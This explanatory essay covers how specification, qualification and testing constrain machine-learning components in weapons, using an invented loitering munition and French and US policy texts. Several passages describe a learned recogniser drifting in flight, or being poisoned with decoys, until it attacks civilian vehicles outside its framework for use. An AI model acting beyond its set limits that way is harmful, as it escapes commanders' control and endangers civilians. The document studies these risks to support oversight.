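# Machine learning in weapon systems: how specification, qualification and testing limit learned behaviour

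## How learned software enters a weapon, and how weapons are qualified

A weapon system is all the equipment that finds a target and acts on it: the vehicle, ship or aircraft that carries the weapon, the sensors, the radios, the computers with their software, and the munition. Such systems have run on software for decades, and for most of that time programmers wrote it as rules that set out what the weapon should do in each case. In machine learning, engineers instead collect examples or build a simulator, then run a program that adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs are good enough. A *learned component* is a part of a weapon's software whose behaviour comes from this process.

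Armed forces accept a weapon only after checking it against written requirements. An inspector can identify which part of a hand-written program meets a given requirement, but can't do this for a learned component, which can also continue training after the weapon enters service. These differences are becoming a pressing problem. According to its magazine Cols bleus (2025), the French Navy wants AI on its combat units by 2030 and, by 2035, data-centred systems that include the real-time functions of combat algorithms.

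### An invented munition

This example uses an invented loitering munition and invented figures. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors detect a target, then dives at it. Command allows this one to attack armoured vehicles inside a 10 km by 10 km square for 30 minutes, and requires it to abort if civilians come into view. Those limits are its *framework for use*, meaning the targets, area, time, constraints and rules of engagement that command sets for a weapon.

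Two of the limits are easy to program. The software compares a satellite position with the four corners of the area, and checks the time limit against a clock. For the other two, nobody knows how to write out, pixel by pixel, what an armoured vehicle looks like from 800 metres up through dust, or what a civilian looks like, so the makers would train a component on pictures.

### Where the learned components sit

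Target recognition is the obvious place for learned software in a weapon. A recogniser takes in a camera, infrared or radar signal and returns a label with a score, such as "armoured vehicle, 0.93". Thales (2024), the French defence electronics group, reports early proofs of concept on camera images and on micro-Doppler signatures, the small frequency shifts that moving parts such as wheels or rotors add to a radar echo.

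Sensor fusion, a task closely related to recognition, combines the signals of several sensors into one picture, so that a radar echo and a warm patch in the infrared count as one truck instead of two. According to Thales, a radar produces terabytes of data an hour and an electronic warfare system produces petabytes. Conventional processing therefore first reduces the raw signal to "tracks" that a learned component can handle.

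Electronic warfare is the contest to detect radio and radar signals, work out what sent them, and jam them. A receiver may have to sort tens of millions of radar pulses a second, as Courtat, Deveraux and colleagues explain in *L'IA dans la guerre électromagnétique* (2026), a paper from Thales. The traditional method compares each signal with a library of known emitters, so it fails when an adversary reprogrammes a radar to send a signal that isn't in the library. Learned components can group unfamiliar signals, flag them as new, and tune a jamming signal in real time.

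Manoeuvre ranges from keeping an aircraft level to steering round an obstacle. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists flight control, vision-based landing and collision avoidance among the civil uses of neural networks. Target assignment matters when software must divide several munitions among several targets. Courtat and colleagues want AI to coordinate electronic warfare payloads spread over many crewed and uncrewed carriers. Allocating warheads is a similar optimisation problem with graver consequences.

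A better test than a function's name for whether it bears on the use of force is whether a different output, with everything else working as intended, would change who or what gets hit. The French Ministry of Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), by France's Defence Ethics Committee, counts identification, classification, interception and engagement as critical functions, and altitude hold, observation and camouflage as low-level ones. Target recognition and target assignment are critical on any reading, but for the rest of these functions it depends on where the output goes. If fusion merges a bus with the track of a tank, the recogniser starts from a false picture. Flight control is harmless when it holds altitude, but not when it steers the final dive. A jammer wounds nobody directly, but the same signal classifier could also mark a radar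 as hostile and so send a missile to it. In the invented munition, nearly every learned component could change who or what gets hit.

### What training does

Most of these systems use neural networks. A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. It multiplies them by other numbers, called *parameters* or weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple function. It repeats these steps layer after layer until it produces a score. The sequence of steps is the same for every picture, and the weights determine what the network computes.

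Training sets the weights. For the munition's recogniser, people would gather pictures and label each one, for example as "armoured vehicle", "lorry" or "civilians present". The training program runs a picture through the network, measures the error between the score and the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with the next picture, perhaps millions of times. If f(x; w) is the network's output on picture x with weights w, y is the correct label, and L measures the error, the aim of training is to find weights w that make the average of L(f(x; w), y) over the training pictures small.

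Tanks and civilians enter that formula only through the pictures somebody chose and the labels somebody attached. If the data contain no tractors with trailers, training sets no requirement for how the network classifies them.

For manoeuvre there is often no correct label, since no one knows the best rudder angle at each instant. Engineers then use reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and receives a *reward*, a number that rates the result. The designers of the munition might give 1 point for reaching a vehicle and take away 10 for leaving the square. They choose the ratio, and the behaviour depends on it. A reward may arrive late, as in a game scored only at the end, and the algorithm then has to work out which earlier moves led to it. Thales notes that because reinforcement learning takes a great many attempts, the training mostly happens in simulation, and its quality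 depends on how engineers handle the "reality gap" between the simulator and the world. That gap is one case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those in use.

### Before, between and during missions

*Off-line learning* is training outside operations, after which engineers test the resulting model and install it. A *frozen model* is one whose parameters cannot change after qualification. Its makers can still produce a new version off-line from new data, which is called *retraining*, and can freeze that version too. *On-line learning* changes the system's behaviour during a mission.

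In the electronic warfare retraining cycle that Courtat and colleagues describe, an aircraft returns with recordings that include signals its software has marked as unknown. Operators confirm and label these signals before the next mission, and the ground station retrains the model. If the designers planned for it, the station needs to retrain only a small part of the network, which takes little computing power and makes the cycle short enough that it could also run during a mission. The same technique would then count as on-line learning, because the model would be updated in flight.

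The same paper describes a less clear case, a Thales tool called Com\* that identifies communication signals by comparing each one with a store of known signatures. An operator can add a new kind of signal from a few examples while the tool is in use. Courtat and colleagues claim this design guarantees that nothing which worked before will break. That seems too strong, because a signal that used to match one entry may lie closer to the new one. Com\* is a tool for analysts and not a weapon, but a weapon that relied on a similar store could also change its behaviour during a mission if someone edited the store, even with every weight in its network frozen.

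Thales grades systems by how far they can adapt in operation. At level 0 nothing changes. At levels 1 and 2 the possible outputs form a known, finite list, and learning can change how the system chooses among them. The choice is deterministic at level 1 and probabilistic at level 2. At level 3 the system may generate new outputs or alter its own structure. Even a low level can allow a dangerous change. If a munition's only outputs were "attack" and "abort", learning that moved school buses from "abort" to "attack" would still be level 1.

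### From military requirement to entry into service

A weapon usually begins with a military requirement, a need stated by the armed forces, such as stopping armoured columns without risking a crew. The procurement agency and the manufacturer turn this need into a *specification*, a written statement of what the system must and must not do, which the makers use to build and test it. In design, engineers split the system into parts and give each its share of the specification. Verification checks each part, and then the assembly, against the specification.

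*Qualification* is the formal demonstration to a procurement or technical authority that the system meets its specification. Thales' *L'Intelligence Artificielle de confiance* expresses this aim well in its definition of validity, which requires objective evidence that the system does everything it must do and nothing else. Showing that it does nothing else is the difficult part, because a munition that hits every tank in the trials may still do something that no one asked for.

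After qualification the weapon can enter service. In France the chief of staff of the service concerned makes that decision, once there is doctrine for the weapon's use. According to Helsing's *Vers la Software-Defined Assurance* (2024), the traditional approval has to hold for the 10 to 15 years before a mid-life refit. To change the weapon during that time, an engineer proposes the change and runs a *regression test*, which repeats earlier tests to check that nothing has broken, and an authority accepts the new version. The French procurement agency, the DGA, provides for technical authority over a system during both its acquisition and its use. A change may also require a new legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to carry out a *legal weapons review*, which examines whether a new weapon could be used lawfully, and France requires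 a further review when a change in functions could affect the earlier opinion.

Throughout this sequence, engineers keep a record that links each need to the parts that meet it and the tests that prove they do. GIFAS, the French aerospace industry association, treats this traceability, from the customer's need through to qualification, as basic systems engineering. The strictest written form comes from civil aviation. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) states the principle of the software standard DO-178, which is that every line of code must be traced to a requirement and every requirement to code. The civil rules don't transfer to weapons in full, because airliners don't face an enemy. But Helsing points out that defence software standards derive largely from military hardware standards and civil software standards. A difficulty in the civil rules is therefore likely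 to turn up in the military ones.

The record for the munition's area limit is short. Under the specification, the munition must not attack outside its assigned square. The resulting software requirement is to compare the munition's position with the boundary ten times a second and block the warhead if the position is outside. A few lines of code do this, and a test inputs a position 50 metres outside the boundary and checks that the warhead stays blocked. An inspector can trace the requirement from the specification to the code and back.

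### Where the trace stops

A specification can state that a weapon must abort when civilians come into view, but if a neural network learned that behaviour, no particular lines of code carry it out. The code only multiplies and adds, and the same code could run a network trained for a different task. The behaviour lies in the weights, of which there might be 20 million. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to say which weights carry out the duty to abort, because an algorithm tuned the values automatically and people generally cannot read the result. The requirement can therefore be traced only to the network as a whole.

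No one can inspect a trained network to confirm that it implements a requirement, so engineers have to get the evidence by running it. Nor can anyone spot behaviour that no requirement calls for. In ordinary software, engineers look for code that serves no requirement by checking which parts their tests have exercised. This check reveals little about a network, because its code has so few branches that almost any input runs all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage. Full coverage therefore does not show whether the recogniser also treats ambulances as targets.

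A frozen neural network ordinarily gives the same output for the same input, so a picture shown to it twice gets the same score. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) nevertheless treats neural networks as breaking this rule, after quoting a report by the European aviation regulator EASA and the company Daedalean that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". A neural network does lack a reasoned path from the requirement to the score, and without one there is no assurance that a slightly different picture would also get a sensible score.

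Engineers have partial substitutes. Courtat and colleagues propose keeping version records of the weights, training settings and data, and running functional tests to see what each change does. EASA asks for controls on data collection and labelling, robustness tests, and performance monitoring. These measures link a model to its origins and results, which is valuable after an accident, but the weights remain unreadable. Dmitriev and colleagues also found a way to meet the existing aviation standard by treating the trained network as a detailed requirement. This works only at level D, the second least severe of five failure grades, where the standard makes no demands about detailed requirements. A component that selects targets is very unlikely to be classed at that level.

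No finished aviation standard had filled the gap by mid-2026. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, was formed in 2019 and has been drafting one, ED-324. They were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development. EUROCAE has a target of June 2027 for a separate study of reinforcement learning, the method behind much learned manoeuvring.

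People who accept all of this still disagree about when a weapon may learn. Some would allow learning only before fielding and freeze whatever passed qualification. This is stricter than the position of the French committee, which in 2021 favoured off-line learning but left room for learning during a mission under clearly specified conditions. Others would retrain the software between missions and test every release before using it, an approach that has support in the American directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Some would go further and allow learning during a mission within fixed limits, perhaps enforced by a *safety monitor*, separate and simpler software that overrides any output that would break a limit. Others would exclude any weapon whose learned behaviour its users cannot foresee, regardless of when it learned that behaviour.

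## The case for learning only before fielding

The strictest view is that all learning should end before a weapon reaches its users. The armed forces use only the frozen model that passed qualification, and any later change in behaviour requires taking a new model through the whole process again.

France's Defence Ethics Committee has come close to this view. In January 2020 the minister of the armed forces asked the newly created committee for an opinion on autonomous lethal weapons. Its 18 members included retired generals, lawyers, a procurement engineer, a neurologist and the head of a banking group. In the opinion, which the French Ministry of Armed Forces published in April 2021, they accepted a good deal of automation in weapons but were much more wary of weapons that keep learning.

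### What worried the committee about learning

The committee held that confidence in a weapon depends on its qualification and on assurance that it does only what its designers intended. Machine learning makes that confidence harder to establish, even if the model never changes after training. Someone has to work out what the training data contain, and an officer who asks why the munition chose one vehicle over another may get no usable answer. The committee thought people might well mistrust such a weapon.

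Learning that continues during a mission adds other risks. The committee warned that unless someone controls what the system learns, it could start to behave in unexpected or unwanted ways, outside the framework for use. It also becomes difficult to track the weapon's configuration, meaning exactly which software version it is running, and to vouch for its reliability over the years. The weapon's capabilities could stop matching what command intends to do with it and what the troops have trained for.

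Suppose command launches 50 of the invented loitering munitions, and each continues to train on what its camera records. Half an hour later, they are running 50 different recognisers, none of which was covered by the trials. If one munition hits an ambulance, the explosion may also destroy the only copy of the weights used to choose the target. In guideline G18, the committee wants qualification to make it possible to investigate incidents. With a frozen model, investigators could run the same pictures through an identical munition from the depot, provided the first one had transmitted them.

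An enemy could also interfere with the learning. The committee lists data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, among the known attacks on machine learning. It doesn't connect this with learning in flight, but the enemy controls much of what the munition's camera records. An attacker has to get at the makers' data to corrupt the examples before fielding, while driving the right decoys around the square might be enough during a mission.

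### From test evidence to a frozen model

These worries suggest an argument for freezing the weights that the committee never set out in full. A network with weights w gives picture x the label f(x; w). If the makers run the munition's recogniser, with weights w₀, on 10,000 trial pictures and it mislabels 10, they have measured an error rate of about 0.1% for the function f(x; w₀) in conditions like those of the trials. Because the makers can't read the weights, they have no explanation of this result that would also cover a network with other weights.

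Now suppose the munition learns in flight and its weights become w₁. Let d be the share of pictures on which the two networks give different labels. Whenever the new network is wrong, either the old one was wrong too or the two disagree, so

error rate of f(x; w₁) ≤ error rate of f(x; w₀) + d.

If the two networks give different answers on 1% of pictures, the new error rate could be as high as 1.1%, eleven times the figure the authority accepted. It could also be lower, since the update was meant to improve the recogniser. To find out, someone has to test the new network on a large set of labelled pictures. The munition could carry the old trial pictures and run this test in flight, but those pictures would not include the conditions it was adapting to.

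An update that corrects how the system labels tanks in heavy dust may also change how it labels a school bus in the same conditions, so the update itself is little reassurance.

If an authority should accept a weapon only on evidence about the function that will choose targets, then learning has to stop before the authority collects that evidence. This is the case for frozen models, but the inequality shows a weakness in it, because the evidence weakens in proportion to d and doesn't become worthless at the first change. A designer who could guarantee in advance that d would not exceed one in a million would seem to have answered most of the argument. A supporter of freezing can reply that d is an average, so it doesn't show which pictures are affected. If school buses make up one picture in a million, every one of them could change its label within that limit.

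### Weapons that can change their own rules

The committee instead relied on a distinction between two kinds of weapon. It defined a *lethal autonomous weapon system* as one that can change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework for use, particularly the rules on engaging targets, and can compute decisions to act without human command assessing the situation. A *partially autonomous lethal weapon system* can also identify and engage targets, but only after command has assessed the situation and assigned it those tasks within limits of time and space. It cannot compute a lethal decision that would alter its own field of operation.

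The committee wants France to refuse to use, make or export fully autonomous weapons. It argues that such a weapon would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must be free to decide how it uses its armed forces, and offer no assurance of compliance with humanitarian law. A 2020 report to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, had found that fully autonomous lethal weapons were of no operational interest to French forces, because every lethal system has to fit into a chain of command. According to the trade publication ActuIA, the ministry first responded to the committee's opinion by condemning weapons that can change their own rules for lethal force beyond the framework initially set.

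The committee accepts partially autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Under the most important, guideline G6, command must set a framework for each mission. The weapon must never operate without a framework, and it must not be able to leave the framework unless the chain of command intervenes.

Other French definitions of autonomy don't mention learning. In the 2020 parliamentary report, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and engage a target on its own in a changing environment. *Deus ex machina* (de Rochegonde, 2022) reserves the word for weapons with humans entirely "out of the loop", neither taking the decisions nor supervising them. The invented munition, out of radio contact and with every weight frozen, would probably be autonomous on both definitions. The committee would call it only partially autonomous, provided it had the required safeguards, because command chose the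 square, the half hour and the kind of target.

Whether learning in flight would make a munition fully autonomous depends on which part of the committee's opinion one reads. In the summary, the committee describes fully autonomous weapons as able to change their rules and therefore likely to leave their framework, so a munition that adjusted its own recogniser might already be prohibited. The formal definition requires the change to go beyond the framework, so a munition that learned to recognise tanks better through dust could still count as partially autonomous. In paragraph 118, which supports this more permissive reading, the committee accepts that partially autonomous weapons may carry machine-learning software that changes their own rules, or those of another weapon, during a mission, as long as the chain of command prevails.

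The French joint doctrine centre, whose definitions the committee included in an appendix, is stricter. Under its definition, a semi-autonomous system does not modify its programming, tactical libraries or rules of engagement without human intervention. That would exclude a weapon that added entries to its own store of known signals in flight, but not one whose operator added them.

### Why proper use is not enough

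The committee didn't think careful use by commanders was a sufficient basis for distinguishing permitted weapons from prohibited ones, even though such care could in principle keep any weapon within its limits. In paragraph 55 it grants that exceeding the specification might, in exceptional cases, bring an operational advantage, and that command might find this acceptable. It concludes that the distinction must therefore rest on technical or organisational safeguards, such as devices, qualification and certification, or features of the design itself. If the distinction depended only on an officer's restraint, it would be weakest when that officer was losing a battle.

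The committee had other reasons to doubt that people would show restraint. Soldiers may come to trust automated suggestions blindly. Political leaders and commanders may be tempted to send these weapons on missions that don't fully justify them, because none of their own soldiers are at risk.

*Éthique et diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2022) attributes most war crimes to the misuse of permitted weapons, and treats how a weapon is used as more important than the weapon itself. Freezing a model does not guarantee lawful use, since a commander could still send a well-qualified munition over a crowded market. But commanders can use a weapon properly only if they know what it will do, and with a learned component most of that knowledge comes from tests. The committee asks for both proper use and safeguards.

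Its demand for safeguards also strengthens the argument from test evidence. If learning leads the recogniser to label buses as armoured vehicles, the munition operates outside its framework even though the framework's text is unchanged, and the earlier tests cannot rule this out. So if a weapon needs qualification to count as partially autonomous, its makers cannot show that it still meets that definition while its recogniser is changing.

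The committee did not go that far. Its list of safeguards also includes devices, which may be enough for some limits. The position check and the clock would enforce the limits on area and time whatever the recogniser learned, so the case for freezing the recogniser is much stronger for the choice of target than for those limits.

### What the committee left open

In paragraph 119, the committee accepts that forces may study new tactics during a battle, but it wants machine learning to stay within the weapon's capabilities and general framework for use. The English version recommends keeping machine learning "for off-line use", so that people retain control over the data and changes to the system.

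The French original, the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), is softer. It attributes the preference to certain principles for specifying and qualifying AI, which tend to favour deferring further learning, meaning any learning after the original training. This wording therefore fits a weapon that its makers retrain between missions as well as one they never retrain. A supporter of permanent freezing can cite it against learning in flight, but not against retraining between missions.

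The committee expresses only a preference even against learning in flight. Guideline G9 calls for clear conditions on continuous learning during a mission, and the French text asks for a definition of the conditions that *authorise* it, which would be unnecessary if such learning were never allowed. The committee did not supply those conditions, leaving the hardest part of the question to others.

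Its other guidelines set some limits. Under G7, the chain of command must explicitly validate any new framework for use, even in an emergency. A munition out of radio contact cannot get that approval, and the doctrine centre's definition requires a semi-autonomous system that unintentionally loses its link to comply strictly with the last framework it received. So such a munition could not add a new class of target on its own. G9 leaves open whether it could learn to recognise the old class better.

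The concession in paragraph 55 that command may sometimes go beyond the specification is a problem for the strict view. Freezing is supposed to keep weapons within their test evidence, but under this concession forces will sometimes use a weapon in conditions that its tests never covered. G18 limits this problem by allowing commanders to change an assigned mission but requiring a regulated technical and operational process for any change in the weapon's field of employment. An emergency override might still bypass that process.

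An officer who overrides a specification has at least made a deliberate choice and can answer for it afterwards. If a munition learns in flight and its weights drift until it counts buses as targets, no one has made that decision. The people who allowed the learning are still responsible for it, but they may not have known what they were allowing.

### The guidance on specifying and qualifying AI

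The committee wrote that certain principles favour deferred learning, relying on engineering guidance it did not name. Such guidance apparently existed by April 2021, because the French version of G20 recommends *keeping* the documentation on specifying and qualifying AI in weapons up to date with the state of the art. G20 also recommends that everyone who designs and builds the weapon adopt this documentation. The opinion's appendix of reference texts lists laws and treaties but no engineering documents.

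This kind of guidance would normally concern the procurement agency, the DGA. Its head defines technical measures for the safety of people and property in the systems it buys for the forces, and one member of the committee was an adviser there. However, the committee does not attribute the principles to the DGA or report any test that a learned component would have to pass under them.

It briefly describes the ministry's work on the risks of AI, which began in 2019. One approach is to assess each function's potential impact together with how closely people supervise it. A function with a large potential impact and little supervision needs the most extensive qualification. The committee also wanted qualification to take account of whether people can interpret and audit the function, and whether its makers can guarantee its results, but it set no threshold for any of these.

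The munition's recogniser would need the strictest treatment, since it determines what the warhead hits and there may be nobody watching. A tool that sorts radio signals for an analyst, who confirms each result before anyone acts on it, would need less. An authority could therefore reasonably require freezing for unsupervised target recognition and still allow some learning in a tool whose mistakes a person has time to catch.

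### When a frozen model ages

A network's error rate depends on both its weights and the pictures it receives. Freezing fixes the weights, but the enemy can still change the pictures. If the enemy adopts a new camouflage cover, one picture in ten now shows a covered vehicle, and the recogniser mislabels a fifth of those, its overall error rate rises from 0.1% to about 2.1% with no change in the weights. That is nearly twice the worst case in the earlier example of learning in flight. The qualification file still describes the function correctly but no longer reflects the conditions in which the weapon is used.

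This is the most serious objection to the strict view. How soon it matters depends on how fast enemies adapt, but a weapon may go 10 to 15 years before its mid-life refit, and few recognisers could stay current that long. Helsing, which makes AI-equipped weapons and so has a commercial interest in frequent updates, wants assurance to become a continuous process that helps capabilities adapt.

*Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* (2022), from CREC, the research centre of the French army's Saint-Cyr academy, warns that an algorithm which reconfigures itself without supervision may stop serving its users' purposes. The paper also sees a dilemma, because a country may endanger its security if it gives up networked, self-learning weapons but may lose control of them if it uses them. A third option is to train new models under supervision and freeze each one before use.

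Supporters of freezing answer that people can adapt without a new model. If the new covers defeat the recogniser, command can keep the munition away from the units that use them, shorten its missions or send a different weapon. The committee's text is consistent with this approach, since it restricts what the machine may learn but leaves forces free to study new tactics in battle. However, each restriction reduces what the munition can do, and a commander can impose one only after noticing that the recogniser has begun to fail.

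Freezing also makes every munition fail in the same way. This makes faults easier to correct, because one investigation covers the whole stock and one warning can reach every unit. But it also helps the enemy, because a disguise that works against one frozen recogniser will probably work against all the others until someone replaces the model.

The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (January 2025) makes more allowance for change. Under Principle 7, every military system that uses AI must have clearly defined use cases and be tested, verified and approved, or even certified, for them. Those checks must then be reviewed as the system and its applications change, as often as the stakes require. Guideline 2 calls for assessment and qualification in proportion to the expected benefits and the risks. Proportionality suits an opinion that also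 covers phone translation and the identification of spare parts, but it gives no figure for a weapon that selects targets.

The committee also defined a dependable system as one that produces results matching the specification, lets the people involved understand how and why it produced them, and performs reliably when it meets unforeseen events or data unlike those used in training. By that last requirement, qualification should consider new camouflage from the start. A test on pictures that resemble the training set would not be enough, even for a model that will never change.

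The committee called the ability to retrain and correct these systems with real, annotated data "crucial", and expected it to become more essential as research makes the technology more reliable. It neither repeated nor withdrew its earlier preference for off-line learning. Its support for retraining is hard to reconcile with keeping a model frozen until a refit many years away, but is compatible with a more modest rule that no weapon should carry a model which its authority has not qualified. Under that rule, the makers could keep training new versions off-line, and the dispute would be about how much of the qualification they must repeat for each one.

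## The case for retraining between missions and testing each release

Makers can retrain a weapon on combat data without letting it change during a mission. They collect the recordings it sends or brings back, train a new version off-line and freeze it, and testers check that version before any unit receives it. Supporters accept that an authority should approve a weapon only on evidence about the function that will choose its targets, but they see no reason to go ten years without replacing the first version that passes.

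In the camouflage example, the recogniser's error rate rose from 0.1% to about 2.1% when the enemy adopted a new cover. If retraining on pictures of covered vehicles means it mislabels one covered vehicle in 50 instead of one in five, the overall error rate falls to about 0.3%, assuming covered vehicles still appear in a tenth of the pictures and nothing else has changed.

Learning in flight might make the same correction sooner, but off-line retraining gives people time to look at the data before the weapon learns from it. An enemy can still put decoys in front of the camera, but the decoys then have to fool whoever labels the pictures. The drawback is that munitions in use keep the old fault until the new release has passed its tests. This delay matters more when the enemy changes quickly, and Helsing cites Ukraine as a war in which software updates help forces keep up with new threats.

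### Directive 3000.09

The United States was the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Gregory Allen in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022). The Department of Defense first issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and replaced it in January 2023 with a new edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Neither edition bans autonomous weapons, but both require rigorous verification, realistic testing, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

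Under the 2023 edition of the American rules, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't. Command gives the invented munition only a class of target, so it is autonomous under the American rules, although the French committee could call it partially autonomous.

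The two editions differ in what they require when a weapon changes after its first operational trials. In 2012 the Department of Defense required verification and testing of any further change, to ensure that it had not degraded critical safety features. This included a regression test of the software, automated where feasible, to identify any new *operating states* and any change in the *state transition matrix*. An operating state is a variable that reflects the system's status. The munition's states might be transit, search, dive and abort, and the matrix would record which can follow which. A new state needed its own testing, and a change to the matrix could require retesting the whole system.

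The 2023 edition still requires further changes to be tested but drops the term "regression test". Testers must instead use the best methods available to the department to check that critical safety features still work. A new or revised state must undergo "appropriate and tailored" testing, as instructed by the director of operational test and evaluation, whose Pentagon office oversees realistic trials of new weapons. This leaves more to the director's judgment than the 2012 wording did.

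Neither edition mentions machine learning in these clauses, and it isn't obvious that retraining creates a new operating state. After retraining, the munition still searches, dives and aborts, so on an ordinary reading its states are the same as before, even if it now dives at a vehicle it used to ignore. But if the "status of the system" includes the 20 million weights, every release is a new state. The definition allows both readings. Since testers must check any change in some way, the choice of reading determines how much testing a release receives.

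Two additions in the 2023 edition of the American policy favour retraining. Testing must confirm that a system's "autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must also verify that its makers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone is monitoring changes in its surroundings, input data and use. A munition whose model nobody could replace would apparently fail that check.

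The directive doesn't prohibit learning during a mission. However, a change made in flight is a change to the system, so it needs testing unless the testers have already accepted the learning procedure as part of the design.

### Whether each retraining reopens senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Under the 2023 edition, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The invented munition fits none of the exemptions, which cover semi-autonomous weapons, some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against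 equipment.

Allen asked in the CSIS article whether a weapon would have to go through this review again after each retraining. If so, he warned, a formidable barrier could become insurmountable. By his account, no part of the department had yet tried to get a weapon through the review. He proposed that senior officials approve the process instead of each product. They would examine how the makers produce new training data and how testers judge an update, and would list in advance the new features that require another review. Allen compared this to how regulators handle software updates in cars.

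The 2023 edition answered part of his question. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, enough to put it outside the scope of the earlier approval. Routine retraining doesn't automatically reopen the review. But the department didn't define "substantially" or give examples.

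The word "algorithms" makes the line harder to draw, because it is unclear whether a network with new weights is a new algorithm. The department's separate 2024 testing manual defines an algorithm as the mathematical process that creates a model when it runs on data. By that definition, retraining produces a new model with the same algorithm, so it doesn't count as a change of algorithm. But the directive refers to reprogramming algorithms on new data, which suggests that new data do change them. A service could therefore cite the manual to avoid a review, even if an official cited the directive to ask for one.

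The wording does guard against gradual change. A modified weapon has to stay within the scope of what senior officials approved. If the makers issue 20 releases, each slightly different from the one before, release 20 still has to fit that approval, however closely it resembles release 19. But the directive doesn't clearly assign anyone to check this. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service or another part of the department requests it. In practice, the service that wants the new release will probably make the first judgment.

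This text is compatible with Allen's idea of approving the process but doesn't require it. Senior officials could extend their approval to future models that are trained on specified kinds of data, for specified targets, and pass specified tests. For the invented munition, they might approve any retrained recogniser whose targets are still limited to "armoured vehicles" and that mislabels no more civilian vehicles than the original did. That would give makers and testers a clearer standard than the word "substantially".

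The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 edition expressly excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 edition omits that exclusion, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of modifications, and the waiver doesn't cover the directive's testing rules.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year (Mondaq, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, 2026). The update is meant to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but as of October the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

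Mondaq reports that the same memorandum calls for contract terms to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that the security agencies rely on. Such terms would presumably prevent a manufacturer from sending a retrained model to munitions in the field on its own initiative.

### What operational testers must do

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons whether or not they contain a learned component. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), gives more detailed rules for testing AI. Operational testing examines whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing examines how lethal it is and how well it survives attack.

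Much of the manual concerns keeping the data used to train a model separate from the data used to test it. Developers train the model on one set of examples, tune its settings on another, and measure the finished model on a third, which they share with the testers. The testers also need an independent set that the developers never see. This set can't contain any examples from the other sets, and it has to include unfamiliar conditions as well as familiar ones. Otherwise, a recogniser could score well on pictures its developers had prepared it for and still fail on an unfamiliar road.

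Frequent releases weaken this secrecy. If testers use the same withheld pictures for every version and report the results, the makers gradually learn what the pictures contain, even if they never see one. Under the manual, the independent set should grow over time, which partly addresses the problem.

Test plans must state when, how and how often the makers train each model, including any training during the tests. They must also identify the regression and validation tests that this training requires. Testers also need a record of each version of the data and the model. Before the weapon is fielded, the programme manager must set the criteria that will trigger further operational testing. Once it is in service, testers must support monitoring, the ability to return to an earlier version, and early detection of data drift, which is distribution shift that develops during use.

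Returning to an earlier version carries risks. If version 2 of the recogniser mislabels buses, the depot can reinstall version 1, but version 1 still has whatever fault version 2 was meant to correct. People also know how version 1 behaves only in the conditions in which they tested it.

Testers must also consider that two training runs on the same data may produce different models. Retraining therefore differs from an ordinary software correction, in which a programmer changes one rule and leaves the others alone. A second run, even without new pictures, might change how the recogniser labels some buses. Compressing the trained model to fit a small processor can also alter its behaviour, so testers have to evaluate the version that will fly.

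The manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures are more mature. It covers the munition's recogniser, which learned from labelled pictures. If engineers used reinforcement learning to train the software that steers the final dive, the directive would still require them to test it, but the manual's detailed procedures would not apply.

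### Adding a vehicle to the recogniser

Suppose the enemy deploys a new eight-wheeled troop carrier, and the hypothetical munition's recogniser misclassifies it as a lorry. Munitions and reconnaissance drones transmit pictures of the carrier, people label 4,000 of the pictures, and the makers train version 2 and freeze it.

Testers can begin by running both versions on the 10,000 pictures from the original trials. Version 1 mislabelled 10 of them. Version 2 corrects 4 of those mistakes and makes 3 new ones, so

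errors of version 2 = 10 − 4 + 3 = 9.

The error rate has fallen from 0.10% to 0.09%, and an authority that looked only at the rate would accept the release. A regression test should find the 3 new mistakes. If all 3 are buses that version 2 labels as troop carriers, the release is more dangerous to civilians despite its lower error rate.

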